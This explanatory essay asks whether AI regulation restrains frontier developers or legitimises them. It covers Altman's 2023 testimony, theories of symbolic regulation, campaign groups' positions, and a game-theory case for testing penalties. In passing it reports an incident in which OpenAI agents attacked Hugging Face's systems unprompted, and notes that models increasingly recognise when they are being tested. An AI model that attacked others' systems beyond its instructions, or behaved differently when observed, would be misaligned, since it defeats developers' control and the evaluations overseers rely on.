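# Does Regulating AI Restrain the Industry or Legitimise It?

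## What it means for a rule to constrain an industry or to legitimise it

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means the laws and official rules that govern how companies build, test, release and use AI systems. Most people who ask for it see it as a restraint on those companies. Some people who fear advanced AI think it restrains very little and mainly makes the companies' work look acceptable. Others think it protects the largest companies from smaller rivals. People voiced all of these opinions in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive asked the United States Senate to regulate his industry, six months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT.

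### The request of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. When a senator asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape. In his written statement, he called it "essential" to develop regulations that encourage safety while preserving people's access to the technology's benefits (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*).

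Taken at face value, Altman's call for licensing is a request for heavy restraint. Senator Lindsey Graham said that an agency with power over licences could put a company out of business, and Altman agreed that it should have that power. He also wanted the burden to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and to spare start-ups. But he wanted licences to apply to future systems, as developers approach AI of general human ability, and not to the models then on sale. When Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he would pause development for six months, as an open letter had recently urged, Altman said he preferred audits and safety standards to a "calendar clock pause".

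Listeners interpreted the request for regulation differently. Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Senator Richard Blumenthal said that industries often favour rules in general and oppose every rule in particular, but he thought the willingness in the room was genuine. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* described the request as a "smart maneuver", since a company that expects regulation benefits from welcoming it and helping to shape it. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, was more suspicious. In The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, she predicted a "superficial checkbox exercise" in which companies would get their licences, carry on as before and face no real liability. Emad Mostaque,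 who ran the rival company Stability AI, told The Verge that regulation "invariably favours incumbents".

Two years later Altman told senators that government approval of models before release would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported. He may never have meant the first request, or he may have changed his mind as the politics changed. Outsiders cannot easily tell, and for most purposes they don't need to. Whether a company asks for a rule sincerely or cynically doesn't determine whether the rule will bind it or do nothing. A rule's effects are easier to check than the motives behind it, provided the terms for those effects are clear.

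### What "constrain" means

A rule constrains a developer when it makes the developer do something costly, delay something or give something up, and the developer would not have done so otherwise. Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. (Each law draws that line by computing power, revenue or both.)

The last part of the definition is the hard part to check, because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the rule. The usual substitutes are what it did before, what similar companies do where the rule does not apply, and what it planned to do. The six-month pause shows why plans matter. Altman testified that OpenAI was not training its next major model, GPT-5, and had no plans to start within six months. If so, a pause on training such models would have restricted OpenAI little in that period,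 though it sounds like the harshest measure anyone raised at the hearing. The same pause could have greatly disrupted a rival that had scheduled a training run.

These comparisons can mislead in both directions. A law that copies what companies already do may look strict but change nothing when it takes effect, though it may later stop a company from dropping the practice. A simple before-and-after comparison can also understate a rule's effect if companies change their behaviour before enforcement begins. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of half a decade of empirical research, found many papers in which companies did this because they expected regulation.

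The same review calls it "symbolic compliance" when companies adopt the documents and review procedures a regulator expects without materially changing their practices or the risks. Even this technically meets the definition of a constraint, since paperwork takes staff time, but the constraint is tiny for a company with billions in revenue. The useful question is therefore usually how much a rule constrains and whom. A constraint also doesn't guarantee safety, because a company can spend heavily on a procedure that prevents no accidents.

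### What "legitimise" means

A rule legitimises an activity when it makes the activity more accepted, better protected in law or less exposed to stricter action. Each effect needs different evidence. Surveys and experiments can show whether people accept AI development more readily once they hear that a law covers it. Legal protection can be checked by reading the statute for immunities or for clauses that stop other lawmakers from regulating the activity. Reduced exposure to stricter action is the hardest to establish, because researchers must find out whether the milder rule led legislators to drop or postpone a tougher one.

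Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, define legitimacy as an organisation's "perceived appropriateness" to a social system, judged by that system's rules, values, norms and definitions. Their example is a long-standing food company that shoppers take for granted and do not question, often because a state agency has recently checked it. An official rule can have the same effect on the public. But Deephouse and colleagues regard a company that has passed inspection as less secure than one nobody thinks to examine, because the inspectors will come back. Regulation can therefore also keep a company under scrutiny.

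Legitimacy in this sense can be deserved. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that AI law should explicitly aim for it, so that people can see who wrote the rules for AI systems, understand the reasons and contest the results. He adds that law cannot "substitute for safety". The worry about regulation as cover is that it will win AI more acceptance than its safety justifies.

In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), a study of business regulation, the political scientist Murray Edelman separated the two effects by distinguishing people's interest in resources, meaning goods or freedom to act, from their interest in symbols that a threat is under control. A law can provide such a symbol without changing how resources are distributed.

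### Four combinations

Whether a rule constrains and whether it legitimises are separate questions, and a yes to one does not settle the other.

A rule can constrain an activity and legitimise it at the same time, as a driving licence does. Learners pay for lessons, wait, and have to pass a test before they can drive on their own. Passing gives them a legal right to drive, and other people accept two-tonne vehicles near their children largely because they assume the drivers have passed.

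A ban on smoking in restaurants constrains without legitimising. Smokers have to go outside, and nobody thinks better of smoking as a result.

A rule can legitimise an industry without constraining it. For example, a labelling scheme might let a manufacturer print a green leaf on packaging it already uses, which would reassure shoppers without requiring the manufacturer to change anything. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) counts eco-labels and sustainability reports among the main instruments of greenwashing, though it notes that outside audits give some of them real content.

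A forgotten by-law neither constrains nor legitimises anything. If a town still forbids residents to beat carpets in the street after eight in the morning, but no one enforces or remembers the rule, it doesn't burden or reassure anyone.

The driving licence is the most relevant example for AI, because people in the public debate often assume that a rule must either restrain an industry or give it cover. Evidence that an AI law makes the public more comfortable does not show that the law is empty, and a law that costs companies money may still make stricter rules harder to pass.

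### The tools

Lawmakers and companies have a fairly short list of instruments to choose from.

- A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about its own conduct. No regulator stands behind it, and the company can usually withdraw it.
- A disclosure duty obliges a developer to publish information or hand it to the government. The information may be a safety framework, the developer's published account of how it assesses and limits the catastrophic risks of its models.
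- An incident report tells an authority about a serious failure after the event. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* points out the weakness: the failure may escape notice, or come when it is already too late.
- In an outside audit, a body other than the developer tests its models or examines its safety practices.
- Pre-release approval means that a public authority must agree before anyone may sell or use a product. Marcus proposed it at the hearing on the model of the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines. Altman's licence is a close relative.
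- Liability lets people who suffer harm make a company pay in court. Hawley preferred it to a new agency, on the ground that the regulated industry usually ends up in control of the agency. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more.
- Preemption is a rule in a higher-level law that stops lower levels of government, such as US states, from making their own laws on a matter.
- A halt is a binding stop to the development of more capable AI, or of superintelligence in particular, meaning AI that outperforms humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

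Unlike the others, preemption binds governments and leaves developers alone. By itself it can protect an industry but cannot constrain it. If a statute combines preemption with a disclosure duty, the two parts have opposing effects and a reader has to weigh them separately. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between policies that restrict an activity and policies that enable it by creating the right conditions.

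### Which risks a rule is for

People who argue about AI regulation often have different dangers in mind. One is misuse for mass harm, such as using a model to help build a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. A third is everyday harm, such as a chatbot falsely accusing a law professor of sexual harassment and citing a nonexistent newspaper article, or a bank's software discriminating when it grants credit. Liability suits everyday harms fairly well, because the victims are identifiable and a court can put a price on the damage, but it suits catastrophes badly, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. IBM's 2023 proposal to regulate particular uses rather than the technology itself would cover the bank's software but not a laboratory whose unreleased model is already dangerous.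 Tests before release can catch a model that gives useful advice on pathogens, but they offer weaker protection against loss of control because, as *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* notes, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A halt is aimed at loss of control and does not address everyday harms.

The disagreement is also about which risks rules should address. West complained to The Verge that industry figures "position accountability right out into the future" when they dwell on AI that does not exist yet. Someone chiefly afraid of superintelligence could make the opposite complaint, that rules about today's chatbots leave the main danger untouched.

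### Three positions and where they part

The fig-leaf argument is that regulation, or the call for it, mainly gives cover for continued AI development. Its opponents hold that ordinary safety regulation, of the kind that made boilers and buildings safer, is the realistic route to safer AI. Leicht similarly favours "working on the margins of our current trajectory" over a pause in *Press Play To Continue*. A third position is that regulation mostly protects the largest companies. The campaign group Americans for Prosperity, for example, calls licensing Altman's "regulatory moat" in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*.

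These positions overlap more than their slogans suggest. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* was written by someone who wants a global ban on superintelligence until developers can prove it safe, but who still welcomes each modest law that passes. The camps disagree mostly about five questions that evidence can at least partly answer.

A company's support for a rule does not prove the rule empty, because an industry can gain from a rule that binds it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts it. Weak safety rules that fall only on the specialist can backfire, but suitable standards on both firms can leave both better off, because each can then count on the other's effort. The game is simplified, so it shows only that such an outcome is possible.

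Another question is whether past safety codes prevented deaths, how long that took, and whether the early, weak versions led to the later, effective ones. The comparison with boilers and buildings helps only if someone can specify safe AI the way an engineer specifies a safe pressure vessel, and whether anyone can is a separate question.

The camps also disagree about whether a weak law blocks a stronger one. A weak law might get politicians used to regulating AI, or it might produce what *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* calls "regulation fatigue", the feeling that rules already exist and nobody needs more. That piece looked for research on which effect is stronger and found the results inconclusive.

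Finally, the dispute depends partly on how developers have behaved under current laws. If those laws have made them delay a release, abandon a plan or pay for tests they would have skipped, the fig-leaf argument is much weaker. If developers have only filed documents they would have written anyway, defenders of ordinary regulation have to base their case on stricter laws that do not exist yet.

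## The case that regulation gives cover for continued development

The fig-leaf argument starts with a claim about the technology and gets to politics later. At its strongest it runs as follows.

1. The danger lies in building superintelligence at all, because nobody knows how to control a system that outthinks its makers, however careful they are.
2. The rules that legislators are willing to pass govern how companies build AI and leave them free to build it.
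3. Those rules reassure the public and use up the political will that a halt would need.
4. Such rules can therefore leave the world less safe than an open fight between the companies and an alarmed public would.

The argument that ordinary regulation does harm depends on the third premise, that such regulation makes a halt less likely. The first two premises alone would make it useless but harmless. Someone could believe that superintelligence would be deadly and that current laws barely address it, and still welcome those laws.

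### Who makes the argument, and what they want instead

Most people who accept all four steps want a halt. One example is ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in a blog post that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI, and news outlets reported that it was urging a global pause. In June 2026, ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* objected that the company had not asked for one, and that neither had OpenAI in a similar post a few days after Anthropic's. ControlAI thinks the vagueness is deliberate, because it lets a company express concern to worried listeners and promise speed to investors without committing to anything. Its best evidence is a CNN interview with Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Asked whether Anthropic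 wanted the industry to slow down or pause, Clark replied that it had built powerful technology and added, "We're going to keep building it."

ControlAI does want law, and *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, sets out its position. The group opposes deregulation. It also opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States, because companies could still reach superintelligence by improving their algorithms or building abroad. It wants an international prohibition that takes effect once enough countries have joined, with mutual inspections and penalties such as trade embargoes. Enforcing this would take far more state power than enforcing any current AI law. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the protest group PauseAI also want binding international agreements. All three groups object to ordinary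 regulation because it is weak.

A few supporters of a pause consider regulation slow and often ineffective, and would rather make AI development shameful so that investors and talented recruits stay away. They think official approval does direct damage by making the work respectable. Moral stigma has an advantage over a statute because lobbyists can't get it amended. But it only works on people who care what their critics think, and it would do little to a developer in a country where the public admires the work.

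Critics of corporate power share a similar distrust without assuming that AI will exterminate humanity. The technology journalist Brian Merchant flatly denies that it will, though he grants in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) that the idea may strengthen opposition to the industry. A month later, in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), he accused Anthropic of promoting a draft bill that would require very little of the company while "sapping the political will for more meaningful efforts". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the industry designing its own oversight and wants the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, to enforce the law against AI companies more aggressively. MIRI could call Karpf's programme a fig leaf too, because a government could carry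 it out in full and still permit superintelligence.

### Whether the building itself is the danger

In September 2026 the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Many researchers share some of his fear. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. That is alarming, but it does not establish the first premise, because a researcher who puts the chance at 10% presumably expects that people will probably build advanced AI without destroying themselves.

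Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test a model, how well they can see what happens inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. If he is right about the risk, rules about how to build AI address the main danger, and the fig-leaf argument starts from a false premise.

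In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. Bengio treats such incidents as proof that the companies lack control. Amodei infers that developers need more time to study their models, which he thinks are now advanced enough to be worth studying. Both readings fit the facts, because an accident with today's agents can't show whether better methods would control a much more capable system.

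### Rules about how, and rules about whether

The second premise describes most existing AI law fairly well. Disclosure duties, audits and incident reports are all based on the assumption that companies will go on building. But a rule about how to build AI can also determine whether anyone may build it. If a law required developers to prove that a system was safe before training it, and nobody could, the law would work as a ban.

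Amodei's position has moved towards that line since ControlAI's June essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says that companies must improve their models more slowly, and adds that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His November essay goes further and lists five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. ControlAI regards such self-improvement as the most direct path to superintelligence, so a binding limit would forbid one important route to it.

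ControlAI could no longer fairly say that Anthropic avoids asking for a slowdown, but it could still say that Anthropic refuses a halt. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are too great to forgo. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but expects the proposals to change whenever they get in Anthropic's way, and notes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Proposing a speed limit in an essay doesn't disprove the second premise, though a legislature could disprove it by enacting one.

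### Public reassurance

The third premise rests on Murray Edelman's distinction between symbols and resources. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), he argues that small, organised groups with a lot at stake tend to receive resources, while most other people receive symbols. Railway companies, for example, track every ruling of the commission that sets their rates and usually come away with something tangible. Most other people have no organisation and little time, so when they hear that Congress has passed a law against monopolies, they assume that someone is now dealing with monopolies and stop pressing for action. The government can then leave the law largely unenforced without much protest.

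Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, see a similar danger in Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. They note that it often doesn't publish its results or reveal whether companies acted on them. They fear that the state's job shifts from making AI safe to convincing the public that private arrangements already do. The institute does publish some work, including a report on trends in AI. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI complained that this report does not mention extinction, in the discussion below his February 2026 essay, *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*.

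Governments may tolerate empty rules for reasons other than deception. *Fugazi regulation for AI* (2024) uses "fugazi", slang for "fake", to describe vague moral principles that nobody can enforce. In its economic model, such principles can be a defensible choice when a government cannot tell harmful uses of a technology from harmless ones, partly because some companies may adopt better practices anyway. They appeal most early on, when officials are hopeful but unsure about the technology. An unenforceable AI law might therefore come from a government that is waiting to learn more. That would count against the argument that regulation gives cover for continued development only if the government tightened the law once it had learned more.

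So far, AI regulation has not calmed the American public in the way Murray Edelman's theory predicts. California passed a frontier AI law in 2025, yet a poll that Merchant cited in October 2026 found that a clear majority of Americans thought AI was bad for society and that two-thirds opposed building data centres. People might have been angrier without the law, and experiments on environmental policy have found that voluntary company measures can reduce support for regulation.

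### Compliance as a legal defence

A rule can also protect a company in court. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how this happened with American civil rights law, most fully in *Working Law* (2016). The law banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers responded by writing anti-discrimination policies, opening equal-opportunity offices and setting up complaint procedures. Personnel managers, lawyers and eventually judges came to treat these measures as compliance, whether or not they reduced discrimination. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more willing over time to infer fair treatment from the mere presence of such procedures.

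AI law leaves similar room, because nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a frontier model. Colorado's AI Act, as legislators passed it in 2024, shows how this can work, though it concerned everyday discrimination by AI systems rather than catastrophes. A developer that met the Act's documentation and disclosure duties was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the state's attorney general could rebut that presumption. ControlAI says that in spring 2026 OpenAI endorsed a more direct form of protection, an Illinois bill that would largely shield the company from liability.

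Protective technology can have a similar effect before a case reaches court. Yew and Judge give the example of end-to-end encryption, which keeps users' messages private and also spares a company from handing them to investigators, because the company cannot read them. During the drafting of the European Union's AI Act, Google urged lawmakers to prioritise privacy-enhancing technologies and noted that this would make it hard to show compliance with the draft's training data requirements. Yew and Judge argue that a tool can protect users and weaken oversight at the same time, so a regulator who checks only whether it protects users will miss the harm to oversight.

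Paperwork can also be used against the company that produces it. If a developer publishes a safety framework and then ignores it, a plaintiff can quote the framework as a written standard. Lauren Edelman also accepted that some of the procedures she studied had real effects. Whether compliance gives a company legal protection depends on the wording of the statute and on how far judges look beyond the documents to what the company did.

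### Campaigners drawn into the details

A bill about how companies build AI contains many definitions, thresholds and exemptions that the industry can contest. When California considered the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions throughout the text for openly released models. Anthropic argued that legislators should not be too prescriptive while the science of testing AI was so young. Campaigners who wanted the bill to survive had to respond to such points, which left them less time to argue about whether anyone should build superintelligence.

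Yew and Judge think the argument that the science is too young for legislation reinforces itself. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but too immature to write into law. The proposed remedy is always more research, some of which the companies fund, and that research makes the voluntary commitments look more credible. Both claims about the tests can be true, because a test can be good enough to guide a company's decisions but too unreliable to fix in a statute. But the argument needs an end date, and Amodei's November essay comes close to supplying one by including mandatory testing and auditing among its principles.

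Alfour's essay describes the diversion from the campaigners' side. ControlAI began with short campaigns on the 2023 Bletchley AI safety summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes, with unclear results. It then began briefing British lawmakers directly about extinction and superintelligence, though policy experts had warned that politicians would not listen. In just over a year it briefed more than 150 of them, and 112 backed its campaign for binding regulation. Alfour concludes that most safety organisations wasted years on more respectable topics when they could have spoken plainly.

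One commenter on the essay doubted that the signatures meant much. By the commenter's count, only 35 of the 112 signatories sat in the 650-member House of Commons. A search for public statements by five of those 35 found one speech on the dangers of superintelligence, which drew heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, one of the testing organisations whose work Alfour regards as a distraction. Another commenter thought real persuasion was needed to pass a law that stops companies making money, but not to get a vague statement signed. Murray Edelman's theory raises the same problem for campaigners as for companies, because a declaration against superintelligence can satisfy the people who sign it even if developers lose nothing. Alfour answered that the signatures disprove the experts' warning. They do, but they are much weaker evidence that Parliament would vote for a halt.

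Campaigners who help to draft modest laws may also settle for too little. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a safety advocate, thought some regulation was likely to pass whatever campaigners did, and asked why they should then support "something as weak as the FRONTIER Act" over something more aggressive. His argument is more convincing when a law is coming anyway, because campaigners who hold out for more when one isn't may get nothing.

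### Borrowed reputations

Alfour also says that people who fear extinction from AI can join a developer's safety team, test models for an outside evaluator or a government institute, or write policy papers that rarely mention extinction. Philanthropists can fund any of this work. He considers each choice defensible, but says that together they occupy people who might otherwise have warned the public, and make the industry look responsible. *What just happened?* makes the related charge that over the past decade, alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, helped the leading companies build more capable systems "under the banner of safety".

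In an open letter of October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside these companies isn't slowing the AI race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He grants that there are good reasons to stay, chiefly that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. He doesn't accept all of the argument that regulation gives cover for continued development. He objects that there probably won't be enough regulation in time, and he evidently thinks some way of building AI is acceptable, since he has founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build AI that is safe by design.

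People who leave AI companies disagree about where to go next. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, because he thinks competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) treats outside evaluation as a way to apply pressure, while Alfour counts it among the diversions. Karpf expects evaluators who work inside a company, as Amodei proposes, to be captured, because they will sit beside employees who may earn five times as much and will eventually apply for the same jobs. He compares them with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose the accounting fraud at Enron. He wants government power to back the evaluators, since bank supervisors can do their job only because the law puts them there.

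In his defence, Amodei argues that good reputations can discipline the industry. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If recruits matter that much, Bengio's call for employees to leave could hurt the companies, but it could also remove the employees who care most about safety practices. Insiders can also use their reputation against their employer. BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "playing with our lives". Merchant found that people who rarely talked about AI were suddenly asking him about extinction. They would probably have paid less attention to someone who had never worked at Anthropic.

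The companies' leaders have helped the campaigners in the same way. Alfour says the evidence he shares most often with lawmakers is a 2023 statement on extinction risk that company chief executives and leading academics signed. Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often on AI risk, says Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. That is good evidence against the theory that companies invented the danger to win favourable rules, and it weakens ControlAI's view that the companies are engaged purely in public relations. But the fig-leaf argument doesn't depend on motives, because a sincere warning can reassure people as well as a cynical one can.

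### Whether political will gets used up

The third premise is that political will is limited and a weak law uses it up. Legislative time is limited, and a politician who has voted for one AI bill may feel free to move on. But *The current bottleneck is political will* describes a funnel that policymakers move through as they learn about the problem and become ready to act. On that view, a modest bill needn't use up political will and might build it, since a hearing on audits could be where a senator first hears about loss of control.

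Alfour thinks that most lawmakers haven't heard of superintelligence or extinction risk, and that persuading them is the easy part once they have. If so, debates on weak laws could help his cause, provided that the campaigners who take part say what they actually fear. So his strongest objection is to their silence about extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* praises ControlAI's results with parliamentarians but argues that extinction is the wrong theme for mobilising the wider public, whose pressure politicians also need to feel.

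### What an alarmed government might do

Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that if campaigners convince the US government that AI is immensely powerful and too dangerous for private companies, the government will fund the research for military use, as it has with other powerful technologies. The same researchers would then do the same work for military laboratories. The comparison with open conflict assumes instead that a frightened government would move towards a halt.

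He draws partly on what happened when the same people warned technologists. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, had donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Worries about superintelligence also inspired the founders of OpenAI, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned about AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million. These episodes show that warnings about AI can attract people to build it. They are weaker evidence about governments, which can use laws and treaties as well as money. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, though only after 25 years of military research. Armed forces also have their own reasons to want AI, and Leahy and Alfour note that they already use it in the war between Russia and Ukraine, so the campaigners' warnings may add little to their interest.

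Landau-Taylor's argument differs from the fig-leaf argument in that he sees no good reason to think superintelligence is coming soon and would rather repair the government's general competence than slow AI down. If he is right about how governments react, blunt talk of extinction is riskier than a dull bill about audits, and the campaigners for a halt deserve more blame than the people who draft the bill.

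### When a weak law is worse than none

Simple arithmetic shows what the conclusion of the fig-leaf argument requires. Suppose that a halt would remove the danger completely. Let *p* be the chance of a halt if no weak law passes, *q* the chance if one does, and *c* the fraction by which the weak law reduces the danger if development continues. The weak law leaves the world less safe when

*c* < (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

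If the weak law halves the chance of a halt, the cut in danger it needs to break even depends on how likely a halt would be without it. If that chance is 10%, the law needs to cut the danger of continued development by only about 5%. If it is 50%, the law has to cut the danger by a third, and if it is 1%, by just half a percent.

The fig-leaf argument is therefore strongest for people who think that a halt is within reach and that current rules do almost nothing. Alfour, who expects support for his campaign to snowball, can consistently reject weak laws if he also thinks they distract lawmakers. For someone who thinks a halt is unlikely, opposing a weak law makes sense only if they believe it does almost nothing to reduce the danger. The conclusion also reverses if the weak law makes a halt more likely, for example by giving officials the power to inspect developers and the evidence to justify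 stronger action. Such a law would be worth passing even if it did nothing else for safety.

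## The case that regulation is the realistic route to safer AI

People who put their hopes in ordinary regulation usually expect companies to go on building more capable AI for now, because investors are paying for it and no government has ordered frontier developers to stop. If they are right, campaigners can currently influence how carefully companies build AI, but not whether they build it. Testing a model for another month may still prevent some accidents, even if it does nothing about the danger MIRI fears most.

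Supporters of regulation think a modest law makes stronger laws easier to write and enforce. A disclosure duty lets officials see what companies are doing, an agency employs people who can interpret what they disclose, and a statute creates legal powers that a later legislature can extend. A halt to AI development would need all of this, so even people who want one have a reason to support a modest law first.

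### What a halt would require

If Congress banned all training runs above a certain amount of computing power, it would still need regulators to enforce the ban. They would have to find the large clusters of chips and learn what companies were running on them. They would have to tell forbidden training runs from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions with an existing model, and companies would have a strong incentive to blur the difference. They would also need the authority to enter a data centre and shut a run down. ControlAI's own plan for an international prohibition relies on mutual inspections, which a country can't take part in without inspectors.

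Many people inside the industry agree that these tools are missing. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz backed the request, arguing in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people can disagree about whether a slowdown is needed now and still agree that governments must lay the groundwork for one.

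The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, looked at how the United Kingdom regulates medicines, aviation, nuclear power and other critical sectors. *Mission critical* (2023), its report, lists powers, resources and information as what the country's regulators need, and gives figures for the scale involved. In 2022 the Civil Aviation Authority had about 1,270 staff and a budget of roughly £140 million, while the Office for Nuclear Regulation had 671 staff and about £90 million. By October 2023, the government had committed a one-off £100 million over 18 months to its new Frontier AI Taskforce, or about £67 million a year.

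American legislators are also short of expertise. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes company-sponsored briefings taking the place of independent advice, while Meta alone spent $26 million on lobbying in a year. In 2024, Semafor asked Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, why companies that already limited their models needed a law. He argued for disclosure, saying, "We don't exactly know what the companies are doing."

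There is some evidence that governments can restrict AI without first building regulatory capacity. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut customers off from its latest models, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. The United States did this without a specialised AI regulator. But officials lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations, and it covered access to finished models. Enforcing a ban on training for years, against companies or countries trying to evade it, would be much harder.

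Seeing a danger doesn't guarantee that governments will act on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that after decades of evidence on climate change, governments still treated it as a research question and put off regulating. An AI agency could likewise collect safety frameworks every year and never use them. Staff who are good at judging documents also may not know how to inspect a data centre. The capacity argument is therefore much stronger for a law that gives officials powers to inspect and intervene than for one that only asks companies to publish.

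### Why good intentions aren't enough

The clearest argument for regulation comes from competition. In a hypothetical market, two developers can each test a new model fully or skip the tests and release it sooner. The payoffs here are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company. If both test, each gets 3. If both skip, neither gains a lead and both have more accidents, so each gets 2. If only one skips, it wins customers from the other and gets 4, while the company that tested gets 1.

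| A's choice | A's payoff if B tests | A's payoff if B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Test fully | 3 | 1 |
| Skip, with no penalty | 4 | 2 |
| Skip, with an expected penalty of 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Without a penalty, A does better by skipping testing whatever B does, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if B tests, and 2 rather than 1 if B skips. B faces the same choice, so both skip and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if they both tested. A conscientious company can't fix this by itself, because testing while the other skips earns it 1, the lowest payoff.

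Now suppose a regulator penalises skipping by an average of 1.5. If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 2.5 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 0.5 by skipping. Testing is now the better choice whatever the rival does, and both companies end up with 3. Any expected penalty above 1 would work, because a company would otherwise gain 1 by skipping in either case.

In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development should slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) noted that any leading company could in theory slow down at any time, but that the executives' proposals depended on rivals doing the same and partly on government regulation.

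The example assumes that the regulator can catch companies that skip. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, so an expected penalty of 1.5 requires a fine of 3 if the regulator catches half of all offenders, and 15 if it catches one in ten. A regulator that catches few offenders therefore needs much larger fines, but the fines in current state AI laws are small relative to a frontier developer's revenue. The AI Now Institute also treats the size of AI firms as a problem for enforcement.

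It also assumes that the prize for skipping is modest. A company that thought it was about to reach superintelligence first might change the 4 to 100. A would then gain 97 by skipping while B tests, which is more than any plausible fine. The penalty would have to take away the prize itself, for example through a court order to stop development.

This result also depends on the same law covering both companies. Suppose B works in a country with no such rule and skips testing. A still does better by testing, which gives it 1 rather than 0.5, but it would have got 2 if neither company had faced a penalty. Because of the law, A keeps testing and B takes the lead. This is a familiar American argument against regulating AI, with China as B.

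Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that the lead isn't worth much. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a company or country that drops its safeguards gains a few months' advantage, but the added danger remains. In the example, the value of skipping safeguards falls from 4 towards 3, which makes skipping them less tempting.

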